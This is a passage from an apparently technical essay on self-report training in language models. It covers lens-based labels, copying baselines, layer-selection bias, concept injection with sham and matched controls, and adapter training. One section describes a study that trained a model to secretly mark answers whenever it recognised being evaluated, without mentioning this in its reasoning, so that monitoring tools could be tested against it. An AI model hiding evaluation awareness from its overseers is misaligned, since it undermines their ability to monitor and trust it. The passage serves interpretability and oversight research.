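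The token-alternative question partly prevents copying. It asks for the model's strongest prediction other than the word that actually followed, so copying that word from the transcript gives a wrong answer. The model scored 64.7 per cent, compared with 14.1 for the lookup table, and did equally well on the non-modal items. It did much better here than on questions about a given rank, perhaps because the answer is its first choice whenever the text continued with a different word.

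This is good evidence that the model used more than the current token and the visible next word. But a second language model might also guess many of the alternatives from the text, and Geiping's table doesn't include that comparison. The question also doesn't test access to a middle layer, since the answer comes from the final output distribution.

In a lens version, the experimenter could ask for the highest-ranked word at layer 17 other than the model's final top prediction. A model that only repeated that prediction would always score zero. A model could still give the second choice from its final distribution, so the experimenter would need to score that strategy too.

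## Which layer supplies the label, and what agreement between layers shows

The experimenter's choice of layer affects how circular the label is, that is, how often a reporter can succeed by copying the model's output. In the Eiffel Tower example, a lens at layer 39 of 40 will almost certainly give "Paris". A lens at layer 2 may give a word that depends on little more than the current token, "is".

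### Two curves

The experimenter can measure this before training any reporter. Let $z_l$ be the label at layer l, $\hat{y}$ the word that the final scores rank first, and $f_l$ a classifier that predicts the label from the layer-0 embeddings. The two quantities to plot against depth, using texts that the classifier has not seen, are

$$M(l) = P(z_l = \hat{y}), \qquad T(l) = P(f_l(x) = z_l)$$

M(l) is the score of the output-copying baseline at layer l, and T(l) is the score of the input-only baseline.

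For labels from the logit lens, one end of each curve is known in advance, and the experimenter has to measure the rest. Before the first layer, the vector is the embedding of the current token, so the label is the same wherever that token occurs, and a complete lookup table predicts it perfectly. After the last layer, the lens gives the model's output, so M is 1.

Both curves can be high at the same layer. A reader can guess the output on a predictable sentence, so T may be high even at the end of the network. It therefore helps to plot the share of items on which both predictors fail.

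A high T is easy to overlook in the early layers, where labels often look like noise. Gurnee and colleagues found Jacobian-lens readings largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the network. But a word that makes no sense to a person may still appear every time the same token does, and a reporter can memorise that pairing.

### What lens studies have measured

Gurnee and colleagues plotted a version of M for the Jacobian lens, counting how often the model's top prediction was among the lens's highest-ranked words. The rate was near zero in most of the early layers. It began to rise a little over a third of the way through the model, increased slowly, and then jumped in the last few layers.

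*Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) applies the logit lens to two models that take speech as input. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Omni, the final top prediction was among the lens's top three words on about 40 per cent of items. The rate rose further from layer 21 and approached 100 per cent at the end. In Kimi-Audio it was zero until layer 19, then climbed steeply. If the label is only the lens's top word, M can be no higher than these figures. The difference between the two models also suggests that a trainer shouldn't rely on a curve measured on another network.

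A low M doesn't make a label good. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, asked three language models whether news articles were real or fake, with "A" or "B" as the answer. Under the logit lens, accuracy was near zero until about layer 22 of 32, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because the top word in the middle layers was often an ordinary word instead of a letter. A reporter that copied the output would get nearly all of the middle-layer labels wrong, yet those labels give no information about the model's verdict. Rana found a similar delay in a 28-layer model, where the probability of the obvious answer stayed near zero until the last six layers.

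For numerical labels, M should be the accuracy of the best prediction from the output, not the rate of exact matches. Singh, Goyal and Sharma found that the models became overconfident once the answer had emerged, and that the last layers then lowered their confidence. A confidence label from just before this correction would seldom equal the final confidence, but if the gap is usually about ten percentage points, a reporter can estimate the label by adding ten to the final value.

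*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports a curve that looks like M, but it compares the logit lens's top word with the word that actually followed in the text, not with the model's output. Over 204,800 tokens in one twelve-layer model, the two matched on 3.0 per cent of tokens after the first layer, 22.7 per cent after the ninth and 39.0 per cent after the last. The last figure would be 100 per cent if the comparison were with the output. The figures still set a limit on M, because the ninth layer's top word must differ from the output on at least 16.3 per cent of tokens, the difference between 39.0 and 22.7.

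In the same data, the correct next word ranked first at some depth under the tuned lens for 47 per cent of tokens, but the output was right for only 39 per cent. So for at least 8 per cent of tokens, an earlier reading had the correct word and the output didn't. These tokens could be useful test items because the label differs from the output. But if the question is about a passage already in the conversation, a reporter could get them right by copying the next word from the transcript, so the experimenter needs to score that strategy too.

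None of these studies plots T against depth, but an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues provides indirect evidence. They blended the embeddings of two country names and put the blend into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In the early layers, the activation at that position moved gradually from one country towards the other, roughly in proportion to the blend. From about 38 per cent of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country until the blend crossed a threshold, then switched abruptly to the other. When the blend was most ambiguous, which country the activation was close to varied between prompts.

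In these sentences, a label from an early layer would follow the embedding, while one from a later layer would also depend on the rest of the sentence. This suggests that T falls with depth for a predictor given only the current token. It may fall much less for an outsider given the whole sentence.

### Scores that pool the layers

Geiping picks the layer for each lens question uniformly at random and reports a single score across all layers. Copying the output could explain his lens model's 12.4 per cent on ranked words if the lens and the output matched on about a third of the items. Those matches might all come from the last eight of the 24 layers. Scores for each layer would show whether the correct answers came mainly from the last layers. Geiping plots difficulty by layer for routing questions, but not for lens questions.

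His decision-depth labels already contain part of the missing curve. At every layer from the decision depth D onwards, the top lens word matches the output, so

$$M(l) \ge P(D \le l)$$

The true M can be higher, because a word may reach first place, lose it and regain it later. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, warns that later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10. In Geiping's test set, about a third of the items share the most common decision depth, but he doesn't say which layer it is. If it is the last layer, the lens at the layer before it disagrees with the output on those items, which would leave plenty of them for testing whether a model copies its output. If it is a middle layer, a copier would score well from that layer to the end.

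### Why the best-scoring layer may be the most circular

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, used the logit lens to look for words connected with behaviours that a model had learned, such as an interest in German cities. They report results for layers 16 to 32 but base their analysis on layer 32, because late layers gave the cleanest readings. That choice is reasonable for finding out whether the content was present. For self-report labels, however, a clean reading near the end of the network may simply be the word that the model is about to output.

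Choosing a layer by self-report accuracy is riskier. Let c be the model's accuracy on items where the label matches the output, and s its accuracy on the others. Its overall accuracy at layer l is

$$A(l) = M(l)\,c + (1 - M(l))\,s$$

Suppose c is 90 per cent at every layer. At layer 18, M is 70 per cent and s is 40 per cent, so the model scores 75 per cent. At layer 36, M is 95 per cent and s is 10 per cent, so the model scores 86 per cent. A trainer who picks the best-scoring layer will choose layer 36, even though the model rarely succeeds there when its output doesn't supply the answer. A pure copier would score 70 per cent at layer 18, five points below the model, and 95 per cent at layer 36, nine points above it.

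Luck adds a second bias, because the layer with the highest score is likely to have been lucky. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 12 per cent at each of 40 layers, and the experimenter asks 250 questions about each. If the errors in the 40 scores are independent, the best layer will score about 16 per cent on average. Nearby layers tend to have similar errors, so the real inflation would be smaller. Testing the chosen layer on new questions corrects this bias, as it does for the double dipping that Kriegeskorte and colleagues described. It doesn't correct the preference for circular layers, because layer 36 will match the output just as often on the new questions.

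The simplest remedy is to fix the layers before seeing any self-report scores. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, did this in a related experiment. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it recognised that someone was evaluating it, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tested whether researchers' tools could predict the sign from earlier activations. They averaged the Jacobian lens readings over layers 24 to 58, a range based on the depths that Gurnee and colleagues had identified, so their own labels did not influence the choice.

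The model has 64 layers, so the range runs from about 38 to 91 per cent of its depth. Gurnee and colleagues found that between about 38 and 92 per cent, the lens showed persistent content that differed from both the input and the coming output. Their range ends where the match with the next token starts to rise sharply, so it leaves out the layers where a copier would do best. It also leaves out the early layers, where the current token probably determines most of the label. But they located the range in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found more gradual boundaries in some other models, so a trainer who borrows it should still plot M and T for the new model.

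Donnelly and colleagues also show how much selection can inflate a method's apparent advantage. They tested an activation oracle, a copy of the base model with extra training to answer questions about an activation that the experimenter inserts. They reported the one of its 18 combinations of question and layer that had the highest median AUC on the test benchmarks, which was 0.632. AUC is the probability that a random case with the sign scores higher than a random case without it, so 0.5 is chance. With the extra training switched off, the same combination scored 0.362. But when they instead chose the best combination for the version without extra training, that version reached 0.580. The oracle's advantage shrank from 0.27 to about 0.05, and they concluded that it added at most a little information.

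Donnelly and colleagues chose the layer for their linear probes using held-out labels from the base model, which removes the bias from picking a layer that scored well by chance. But in self-report training, a trainer who chose the layer by accuracy on held-out reports would still tend to pick one near the output.

Fixing the layers leaves other choices open. The study had 22 ways of scoring the Jacobian lens at 11 positions in the text, and even the best was close to chance on one of four benchmarks. The text can also reveal the answer even when the layer is well chosen. In one benchmark, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973.

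A trainer could also fix the layer by plotting M and T on separate texts and picking one where both are low. This avoids rewarding copying, but it can select a layer where the label is meaningless, as in the middle layers of the fake-news models. The trainer would still need evidence that the label describes something the model uses, such as a concept swap that changes the model's answer.

### Three meanings of agreement

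A trainer who distrusts any single layer may want to know whether several layers agree. Agreement can mean that the layers give the same label, that a result holds whichever layer the experimenter uses, or that the model's report follows the layer it was asked about. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Agreement between layers is a fact about the labels alone. If the lens gives "Paris" at layers 14, 18 and 22, the experimenter learns something about the network and the lens, but nothing about the reporter, because it hasn't answered a question yet.

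Testing whether a result holds across layers requires a sweep, which repeats the experiment with different settings. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a sweep on Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers. The model could not report its preferences faithfully after the researchers trained all of its layers, but its reports became markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Had they tried only the full model, they would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what it could learn. This sweep varied which layers were trained, not which layer supplied the label, but testing only one label layer could mislead researchers in the same way.

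A result that holds across label layers is weaker evidence against copying. A copier's score at each layer is M(l), so if M is above 60 per cent from layer 16 onwards, the copier will do well at all of those layers and its result will look robust. Plotting the reporter's accuracy beside M makes the sweep informative. Accuracy that rises and falls with M suggests copying, while copying is a harder explanation to support if accuracy stays level where M drops, though the label may still be predictable from the text at those layers.

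### Does the report follow the layer in the question?

To find out whether a report is specific to a layer, the experimenter can ask about layer a and compare the answer with the labels of every layer b. The comparison should use only items on which all the labels and the output differ. If $r_a$ is the answer to a question about layer a, each entry in the resulting table is

$$S_{ab} = P(r_a = z_b \mid \text{all labels and the output differ})$$

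The table below gives invented results for a reporter with some specificity. Each row shows percentages of answers, and each answer can match only one column.

| Question about | Layer-14 label | Layer-18 label | Layer-22 label | Final output | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 14 | 46 | 14 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Layer 18 | 12 | 51 | 13 | 11 | 13 |
| Layer 22 | 6 | 15 | 54 | 14 | 11 |

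The highest number in each row is on the diagonal, so the answer changes with the layer in the question. A model that only copied its output would have 100 in the output column of every row. A model that always used layer 18 would have high numbers throughout the layer-18 column. It would have access to a state that differs from the output, but a single overall score for layer 18 would not show that it ignores which layer the question asks about.

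A model can still produce a strong diagonal by inferring the answers from the text. In the example from Gurnee and colleagues, where the readings are "color", "Mars" and "red", an outsider could work out all three from the question by knowing that categories tend to come first, intermediate steps next and answers last. The experimenter should therefore ask an outsider who sees only the text the same questions about the same layers, and make a second table from the answers. Only the amount by which the model's diagonal exceeds the outsider's is evidence of access.

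Base rates can also produce a weak diagonal. The answers in Geiping's lookup table depend on the layer in the question, even though the table has no access to the current state. Routing labels have one advantage in this test because expert 12 at layer 5 is a different network from expert 12 at layer 6. A reporter therefore can't get the right number by reading a neighbouring layer, except by chance or through a learned association between the two routers.

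Geiping names a layer in each question, so he could make such a table from his models' answers and the labels of the other layers. His published scores compare each answer only with the named layer's label. A similar table could compare nearby tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the middle layers the lens often ranks the same word first at several neighbouring positions. A correct report about "stands" might therefore have come from the vector at "is", and only items whose labels differ between the two positions could show this.

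The table shows which labels the answers match, but not what caused the answers. Changing the activations at a chosen depth while keeping the text the same would test the cause more directly.

### Filtering items by agreement

When several layers give an item the same label, the label can't be a quirk of one layer. This may seem to make the item safer, but Gurnee and colleagues, Geiping, and Donnelly and colleagues report no test of whether such agreement guards against circular labels. The example below is invented, and the procedure that follows from it is only a proposal.

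Suppose an experimenter labels 1,000 items from layer 18, and 700 of the labels match the model's output. That match rate is high for a middle layer under the logit lens but more plausible under the tuned lens, whose predictions tend to settle on the final answer at earlier layers. The experimenter then keeps only the items for which layers 14, 18 and 22 all give the same word.

| | Label matches the output | Label differs from the output | Total |
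|---|---|---|---|
| The three layers agree | 460 | 40 | 500 |
| The three layers don't all agree | 240 | 260 | 500 |
| All items | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

On the full set, a copier scores 70 per cent. On the 500 items that remain after filtering, it gets 460 right, or 92 per cent. The filter made the labels more circular because it removed 260 of the 300 items that a copier gets wrong, but only 240 of the 700 it gets right.

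This happens whenever the layers agree more often on items that match the output (here, 66 per cent) than on items that don't (13 per cent). Such a gap is likely in the later half of a network, because once the output word reaches first place, it usually stays there. Among very early layers, the filter might instead favour labels that follow the current token, which would benefit a lookup table more than the copier.

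The filter can also reverse a comparison between reporters. A model that uses layer 18 and is right on 85 per cent of items, whether or not the label matches the output, beats the copier by 15 points on the full set. After filtering, it still scores 85 per cent but trails the copier by seven points. Filtering the training data could do more damage, because the share of items on which copying fails would drop from 30 per cent to 8, and training would be less likely to teach the model anything other than copying.

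Agreement between layers is useful on the 40 items where the label differs from the output. Some of the original 300 disagreements may be misreadings, in which the lens gives a word unrelated to the concept the model is using. If 90 of them are, a model that is right 85 per cent of the time will score about 60 per cent on the 300 items, because its correct answers are marked wrong when the label is wrong. If only 4 of the 40 labels confirmed by all three layers are wrong, its score on those items will be about 77 per cent, which is closer to its true accuracy.

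This score is less certain because the sample is smaller. Sampling error is about 6 points in either direction with 300 items and about 13 with 40. Matching the precision of the larger set would require several thousand original items.

The experimenter can apply the two filters in either order and get the same 40 items, but it would be a mistake to stop after checking that the layers agree. A cautious procedure would choose the layers in advance, keep the items on which the label differs from both the output and the lookup table's answer, and use agreement only to remove doubtful labels from that set. The experimenter should report scores before and after removing those labels, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the removal.

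The 40 items won't be typical, because they over-represent concepts that last from layer 14 to layer 22, such as an intermediate step that the model keeps using. In the example about Mars, a label that appears at only one of the three layers would be excluded even if the lens had read it correctly. A reporter that does well on these items might therefore still fail on brief concepts. Lasting concepts may also be easier to guess from the text, so the outsider should answer these 40 items too.

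### Why the layers are not independent witnesses

Three matching labels are less reassuring than three independent measurements, because all three layers share one residual stream. In the notation of *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), where $\mathrm{block}_k$ is the update from layer k, the vector at layer 22 is the vector at layer 14 plus eight updates, and each update depends on what was already in the stream:

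$$h_{22} = h_{14} + \sum_{k=15}^{22} \mathrm{block}_k(h_{k-1})$$

Suppose the lens misreads 20 per cent of items at each layer, and each misreading gives one of ten wrong words at random. If the errors at the three layers were independent, all three would give the same wrong word on fewer than one item in 10,000. But if a component of the vector at layer 14 causes a misreading, and no later layer cancels it, the lens may well make the same error at layers 18 and 22. In the worst case, all three would give the same wrong word on 20 per cent of items. Shared errors are more likely with the logit lens because it applies the same scoring step at every layer, so any systematic fault in that step affects all three readings.

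A standard formula shows how little extra layers may contribute. If n readings have equal error variance and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, averaging them reduces the variance as much as averaging this number of independent readings:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation between layers is 0.8, three layers provide about as much information as 1.15 independent readings, and the 35 layers that Donnelly and colleagues averaged over would provide about as much as 1.24. The real correlation may be lower, and an experimenter can estimate it from items with trustworthy labels. Choosing layers that are further apart should reduce the correlation, but the network is then more likely to move from one concept to the next between them, so the labels may differ even when the lens reads every layer correctly.

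A different kind of measurement can provide more independent evidence than a reading from another layer. Gurnee and colleagues checked the label against the model's behaviour when they replaced "spider" with "ant". A fault in the lens that produced "spider" at three layers in a row would not, by itself, have made the model's answer change to match the new concept.

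## Keeping the text fixed while the internal state changes

Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" inside a Claude model, which changed its internal state but not the prompt. An experimenter can test self-reports similarly by running one transcript through a model twice, adding a vector to the activations in only one run, and asking the model about its state after each. A model that uses only the text has no basis for answering differently between runs, so it can't reliably get both answers right when the correct answers differ.

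Let z be the experimenter's choice of which vector to add, if any. If the experimenter chooses at random, without regard to the text x, the text contains no usable information about z for any predictive family V:

$$H_V(z) - H_V(z \mid x) = 0$$

Keeping the text fixed while changing the internal state removes the problem of deciding which outsider to compare the model with. The activations depend on a random choice that appears in neither the text nor the weights, so even an outsider who has both can do no better than give the most common answer.

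The design only works if the text stays the same. A model whose state has changed may write different words, and those words can reveal the change. The experimenter therefore has to ask about the state before the model writes anything, or make the model reread a transcript that was fixed in advance.

The output distribution can change even when the text is fixed. In the Eiffel Tower example, a vector added at layer 17 might move the final prediction from "Paris" to "Lyon" while the sentence stays the same. A model that only repeats its prediction would then change its self-report too. If the lens reading at layer 17 also became "Lyon", the experimenter would still need items where the lens reading and the final prediction differ to tell whether the model is accessing its internal state or copying its output.

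### Concept injection

Lindsey's experiment with injected thoughts, which he ran on Claude, is the best-known use of this design. If v is the vector for the concept and c is the strength of the injection, the altered state is

$$h_l' = h_l + c\,v$$

Lindsey warned the model that a concept might be injected in any given trial, then asked whether it had noticed anything. The prompt is the same with or without an injection, so it can't be the source of a correct "yes". The production models Lindsey tested sometimes detected the injection and occasionally named the concept, with no false alarms in 100 control trials.

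Singh and colleagues point out that Lindsey kept adding the vector while the model wrote its reply, which affects how much each kind of success shows. The answer about detection is the model's first word, so it can't depend on anything the model has already written. The concept the model names later could depend on earlier words in the reply, if the injection had already made the model write about that concept.

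Singh and colleagues found a similar detection pattern in Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, while Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection. Keeping the text identical therefore rules out the prompt as the source of a correct "yes", but other explanations need their own controls.

### Sham runs, matched perturbations and text-only runs

In a sham run, the experimenter asks the same question but changes nothing. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, used sham runs to test eight open-weight models. Mistral-7B reported a change in 94.9 per cent of the trials in which he had altered its activations, which looks impressive until one sees that it also did so in 89.5 per cent of the sham trials. Qwen2.5-7B reported no change in either. Ferrara therefore scores the difference between the two rates. If H is the rate of "yes" answers in altered trials and F is the rate in sham trials,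 then

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A model that says "yes" equally often in both conditions scores zero.

Sham runs correct for a constant tendency to say "yes", but an injection can make the model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Asking unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no" during injection would reveal this.

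Another possibility is that the model detects a disturbance without detecting anything about the particular state. The usual control is a random vector of the same length. But in thousands of dimensions, a random vector lies almost at right angles to the directions the network uses, so it tends to do less damage. Ferrara instead adjusts its length until it changes the next-token distribution as much as the vector under study. He measures the change by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original distribution P and the altered distribution Q:

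$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

He achieved a close match for only one of the eight models, Qwen2.5-7B, where the divergences were 0.231 and 0.234. For Mistral-7B, the random vector was about 40 per cent too disruptive, and for the other six he matched only the size of the perturbation. Even so, most of the models reported a change more often after a random perturbation than after the intended one. Phi-4 reported a change in 58 per cent of random trials and 29.5 per cent of intended ones, which suggests that its reports respond to disturbance in general.

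The third control, a text-only condition, is for experiments in which the model writes something while its state is altered. A model reads the same transcript, including any words the vector changed, with no vector added. If a model names the injected concept in 30 per cent of trials with the vector present and in 28 per cent from the text alone, the state has contributed two percentage points.

### Untrained models at chance

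In his main test, Ferrara asked the model about the change before it had written anything, so the altered and sham runs had identical text. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the reports had an AUC of about 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. He calculated that any undetected advantage would be at most 0.15 percentage points.

That limit applies to Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which supplied all of those pairs. The comparison of all eight models had only 508 pairs, and two of the models contributed just 10 and 12 because most of their answers were unusable. The evidence is therefore strong for two models and much weaker for some of the others. In a separate test on three models, which also altered attention heads and sparse autoencoder features between layers 8 and 31, performance was again close to chance.

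The alteration was detectable in the models' internal states even though they didn't report it. A linear probe at layer 16 distinguished altered from sham runs with 95.8 per cent accuracy in Qwen and 75.0 per cent in Mistral. Probes at several later layers made no errors on the 48 held-out examples. The information was still present shortly before the model answered, though a probe can't show whether the model could use it.

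Ferrara also needed a known positive, a model trained to make the report when only the internal state can reveal the answer. Without one, a score at chance might mean that the test can't detect success. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 400 random vectors and 400 sham runs to detect when a vector had replaced its layer-16 activations at the first three tokens. The model then answered correctly on all 100 new vectors and all 100 new sham runs. The test can therefore detect a strong ability, but it might still miss a weak one. Detecting a new random vector may also be fairly easy, because a model could learn a single sign that something is abnormal at those tokens.

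One result complicates the finding that untrained models report nothing. Qwen2.5-7B always answered that nothing had changed, but its average stated confidence was 0.62 in altered runs and 0.86 in sham runs. Confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.647. The text was the same in both, so the altered state must have affected what the model wrote, though perhaps only by disturbing the computation. Ferrara also selected this case as the largest of eight estimates. Still, scoring only the yes-or-no answer would have missed the effect.

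### When the model's own words reveal the state

Random vectors and zeroed activations have no names, so a model can't say what they are. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) used a state that seems to have a name. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found a direction in open-weight models that separates descriptions of pain from matched descriptions of fear, sadness and other sensations. Ferrara added this direction to the residual stream while models read a neutral task and wrote an answer. He then asked them to choose among pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, and nothing.

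He tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Qwen fine-tuned to stop denying that it has feelings, using three wordings and four strengths. In 35 of the 36 combinations, the model never named pain. In the remaining one, Llama named it in 4 of 120 trials, and in 3 of the 120 from the text alone. Sham runs matter here too, because under one wording the fine-tuned Qwen reported a pattern with no emotional character in at least 90 per cent of trials in every condition, including sham.

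Probing different layers shows where the two routes separate. Ferrara added the vector after layer 16, counting from zero, so the tokens of the later question couldn't access it before layer 17. Up to layer 16, a probe at the end of the question in Llama identified which of seven conditions applied with 37 to 46 per cent accuracy, using traces of the model's altered words. From layer 17 onwards, its accuracy was above 99 per cent.

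By changing the question, Ferrara found that the text-only condition had far understated how much models could infer from the words. At the highest strength, models that read their own altered answers without the vector named pain in 5 of 1,800 trials when he asked about their own state. When he presented the same answers as someone else's writing, unsteered models identified pain in 15 to 79 per cent of trials, depending on the version. If a trained model had named pain in 40 per cent of trials, a comparison with the text-only self-reports could have suggested that it had access to its state, even though an ordinary reader might have done as well.

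Ferrara also tried keeping the vector on while the model answered. At the highest strength, Llama named pain in 37.8 per cent of its reports, but it also named pain 38.3 per cent of the time when he asked it to judge the emotional tone of a neutral passage under the same steering. The vector apparently made "pain" a more likely answer to any question about emotion.

The results for sadness and fear were less uniform. In 6 of 20 comparisons, the steered model named the emotion more often when asked about itself than when asked about the passage. For fear in Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were 37.2 per cent when asked about itself and 7.5 per cent when asked about the passage. General leakage of the steering into judgements of tone can't easily explain a gap that large, although steering may leak differently into the model's answers about itself than into its answers about a passage.

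### Training on identical transcripts

The most important part of the pain study for self-report training is its known positive, in which Ferrara trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to report which direction he had added. He first recorded the model's answer to each task with no vector added. He then used that same answer in every condition, while adding the pain direction, sadness, fear, one of three random directions, or nothing.

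Every transcript appeared in 19 conditions, three strengths for each of the six directions plus the sham run, so the text couldn't help a model tell the conditions apart. If the 19 were equally common, a model that used only the text would do best by always answering "a non-emotional push", which is correct for the nine random conditions, or 47 per cent of the time. Its loss couldn't fall below the entropy of the base rates. To do better, a model had to learn to use something inside the network that varied with the vector.

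The adapter was trained on 80 tasks and tested on 40 new ones. It gave the correct answer in every condition in Llama-3.1-8B and both versions of Qwen2.5-7B, including under a first-person wording not used in training. On the same transcripts, the untrained models never named pain, sadness or fear. A version for Qwen2.5-32B also scored 100 per cent under the trained wording.

This is a good template for non-circular training because it pairs each sentence with every label. The model therefore can't lower its loss by learning which sentences usually go with which labels, as it can in ordinary self-report training. The matched random vectors also prevent the model from distinguishing pain from a random direction by the overall amount of disruption alone.

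The adapter may still rely on the output distribution. The vector changes the model's predictions at every token of the transcript, and the pattern of those changes could reveal which direction Ferrara added. An experimenter could train a classifier on the predictions to see how much they reveal. Another check, from the framework in Ferrara's earlier study, is to weaken the vector until the output distribution barely changes and see whether the reports remain accurate. If they do, altered predictions can't be the explanation. He didn't estimate this for the untrained models because they had almost no overall accuracy to explain.

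The adapter's success also doesn't show which layer it reads. A vector added after layer 16 affects every later layer, so a report based on layer 25 would be just as accurate. Training on lens labels could use the same approach. The experimenter would change the state at one layer, recompute the label, and keep only the items whose new label differs from both the new output and the labels at other layers.

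### Weak transfer to new states

A model that has learned to recognise particular vectors may be unable to report anything else. To test this, Ferrara trained adapters on pain, fear, joy, ocean, bread and one random direction, and then injected five directions that were not in the training. Qwen and Llama both named the trained directions correctly in every held-out task. Qwen named the new ones correctly at most 6 per cent of the time, and Llama never did. The table shows what the models answered instead when the question was worded as in training.

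| New direction | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness | "Pain" in every trial | "Pain" in 80% of trials |
| Anger | "Fear" in 70% of trials | "Fear" in 49% of trials, otherwise "nothing" |
| Calm | Mostly "nothing" | "Nothing" in every trial |
| Music | Mostly "joy" | "Nothing" in every trial |
| New random direction | Mostly "nothing" | "Nothing" in every trial |

Many of the errors confuse states whose trained directions are similar. In Qwen, the direction closest to sadness was pain, with a cosine of 0.51, and the direction closest to anger was fear, with 0.53. The adapters seem to have learned which words go with which regions of activation space, rather than a general ability to put states into words.

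But the test may understate what the models learned. "Sadness" was an available answer during training but never the correct one, so a model could have learned to avoid it. Qwen's results give this some support. When the question used an untrained first-person wording, Qwen named anger correctly in 51 per cent of trials and sadness in 17.5 per cent. A fairer test would make the new words correct answers to another question during training, such as one about the mood of a passage.

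Detection seems to transfer more easily than naming. The adapter in Ferrara's earlier study detected all 100 new random vectors. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained a Qwen2.5-32B model that, according to Singh and colleagues, detected steering in 95.5 per cent of trials with no false positives. But according to Ferrara, the model's skill carried over to new concepts only when their directions were close to the trained ones.

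Lederman and Mahowald found a similar split in untrained open models, which detect that something is wrong more readily than they identify what it is. Singh and colleagues add that the models often guess common concepts. Llama did something like this in the pain study. At the highest strength, under one wording, it reported a change in 8 of 120 trials in which the text-only run did not, and the reverse never happened. It did not name pain in any of the eight.

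A different kind of experiment produced one encouraging result on transfer. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues first trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices using hidden weights, then trained them on examples of accurate reports about those weights. In new domains, the correlation between the reports and the weights that drove the choices rose from about 0.5 to 0.75. Reports about preferences that the researchers had not instilled also improved, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o. However, a model might recall these lasting preferences from memory, whereas an activation changed in a single run leaves nothing for it to recall.

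### When rounding changes the expert

All these experiments create a state that the model would not have had on its own. Geiping avoided this by running the same text alone and in a batch. Batching changes the rounding, which can reverse the order of two experts with almost equal scores.

One of Geiping's criteria for a successful report is that it should change when the state changes naturally, even if the visible text doesn't. He asked the trained model about routing decisions that differed between the two ways of running it. The model usually named one of the two tied experts, but which one was effectively a guess.

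The model failed to choose correctly between the two experts, which is the only part of the task that tests access to its state in a particular run. Naming one of the pair is not evidence of access, because the same two experts are the candidates in both runs and a model could have learned to predict them from the text.

The failure is weaker evidence than it seems, though. The model runs four experts for each token, so swapping the top two leaves both running with almost the same weights. The later layers receive nearly the same vector, and the model has almost nothing to detect. Swapping the fourth and fifth experts when they are tied would be a better test, because it changes which expert runs. The experimenter could then ask the model whether the layer used a particular expert.

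Geiping also forced routing changes that would not have occurred naturally and had not appeared in his models' training. These changes could damage the computation that produces the report. Models trained on-policy still scored significantly above chance in most versions of the test, and did better when trained at higher numerical precision. But they didn't beat chance when he replaced the top expert with a completely random one.

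That exception matters because a random expert is the one that nobody could guess from the text. If the other versions promoted experts that the router already ranked highly, a model could beat a uniform guess by naming plausible experts, without detecting the change. To rule this out, the experimenter would run the same text without the change and count how often the model names the same expert. The random replacement might also have failed because it does more damage to the network. Until someone makes the comparison with the unchanged run, the injected-routing results are only suggestive.

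### Detecting anomalies in general

Even if a model reliably reports injections with the text fixed and all the controls in place, it might be responding to any unusual state, whatever the cause. In Lindsey's design, the trials with an injection are also the only ones with an unusual state, so the accuracy of the reports can't show whether the model is responding to injections specifically or to unusual states in general.

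Singh and colleagues added a condition that changes the prompt instead of the activations. They told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, such as sushi or justice, and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. A model that says "yes" only when someone has altered its activations should say "no" here. But when the only choices were an injection or no injection, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often classified these prompts as injections.

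A two-way choice is somewhat unfair because it gives the model no way to report a strange prompt, so Singh and colleagues added a third option for manipulation through the text. Llama performed near chance and tended to choose the injection option, while Qwen tended to report no manipulation. Gemma-3-27B, which had also reproduced much of Lindsey's pattern, failed this version too.

These failures are striking because anyone who read the prompt could have sorted those trials correctly. A model that can't report a sentence in its prompt may have misunderstood the task, so its failure is little evidence of what it can access internally. The failure does undermine the claim that the model succeeded in the two-way version by recognising injections as injections.

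Singh and colleagues set a stricter requirement, which they call second-order computation, that a model form a representation about another representation. Passing the three-way test would not show that a model meets it. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector's length exceeds a threshold. Such a rule could detect injections reliably without being introspective. To find out whether a model works this way, they suggest testing it on long vectors without an injection and on injections that don't make the vector longer. They would also check whether the model uses the same signal for other purposes, such as hedging an answer when processing has gone wrong.

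A trainer who only wants to avoid circular labels could accept the threshold rule, because it uses the internal state and gives correct answers when the text doesn't reveal them.

### Injected states and natural ones

An injected state may also be a poor substitute for a natural one. In the pain study, injection strength is the length of the added vector relative to the typical length of the residual vector at that layer. Ferrara used strengths from 0.3 to 1.5, so the longest added vectors were 1.5 times as long as a typical residual vector. An adapter trained on these examples might learn to detect injected vectors, which never occur in ordinary use.

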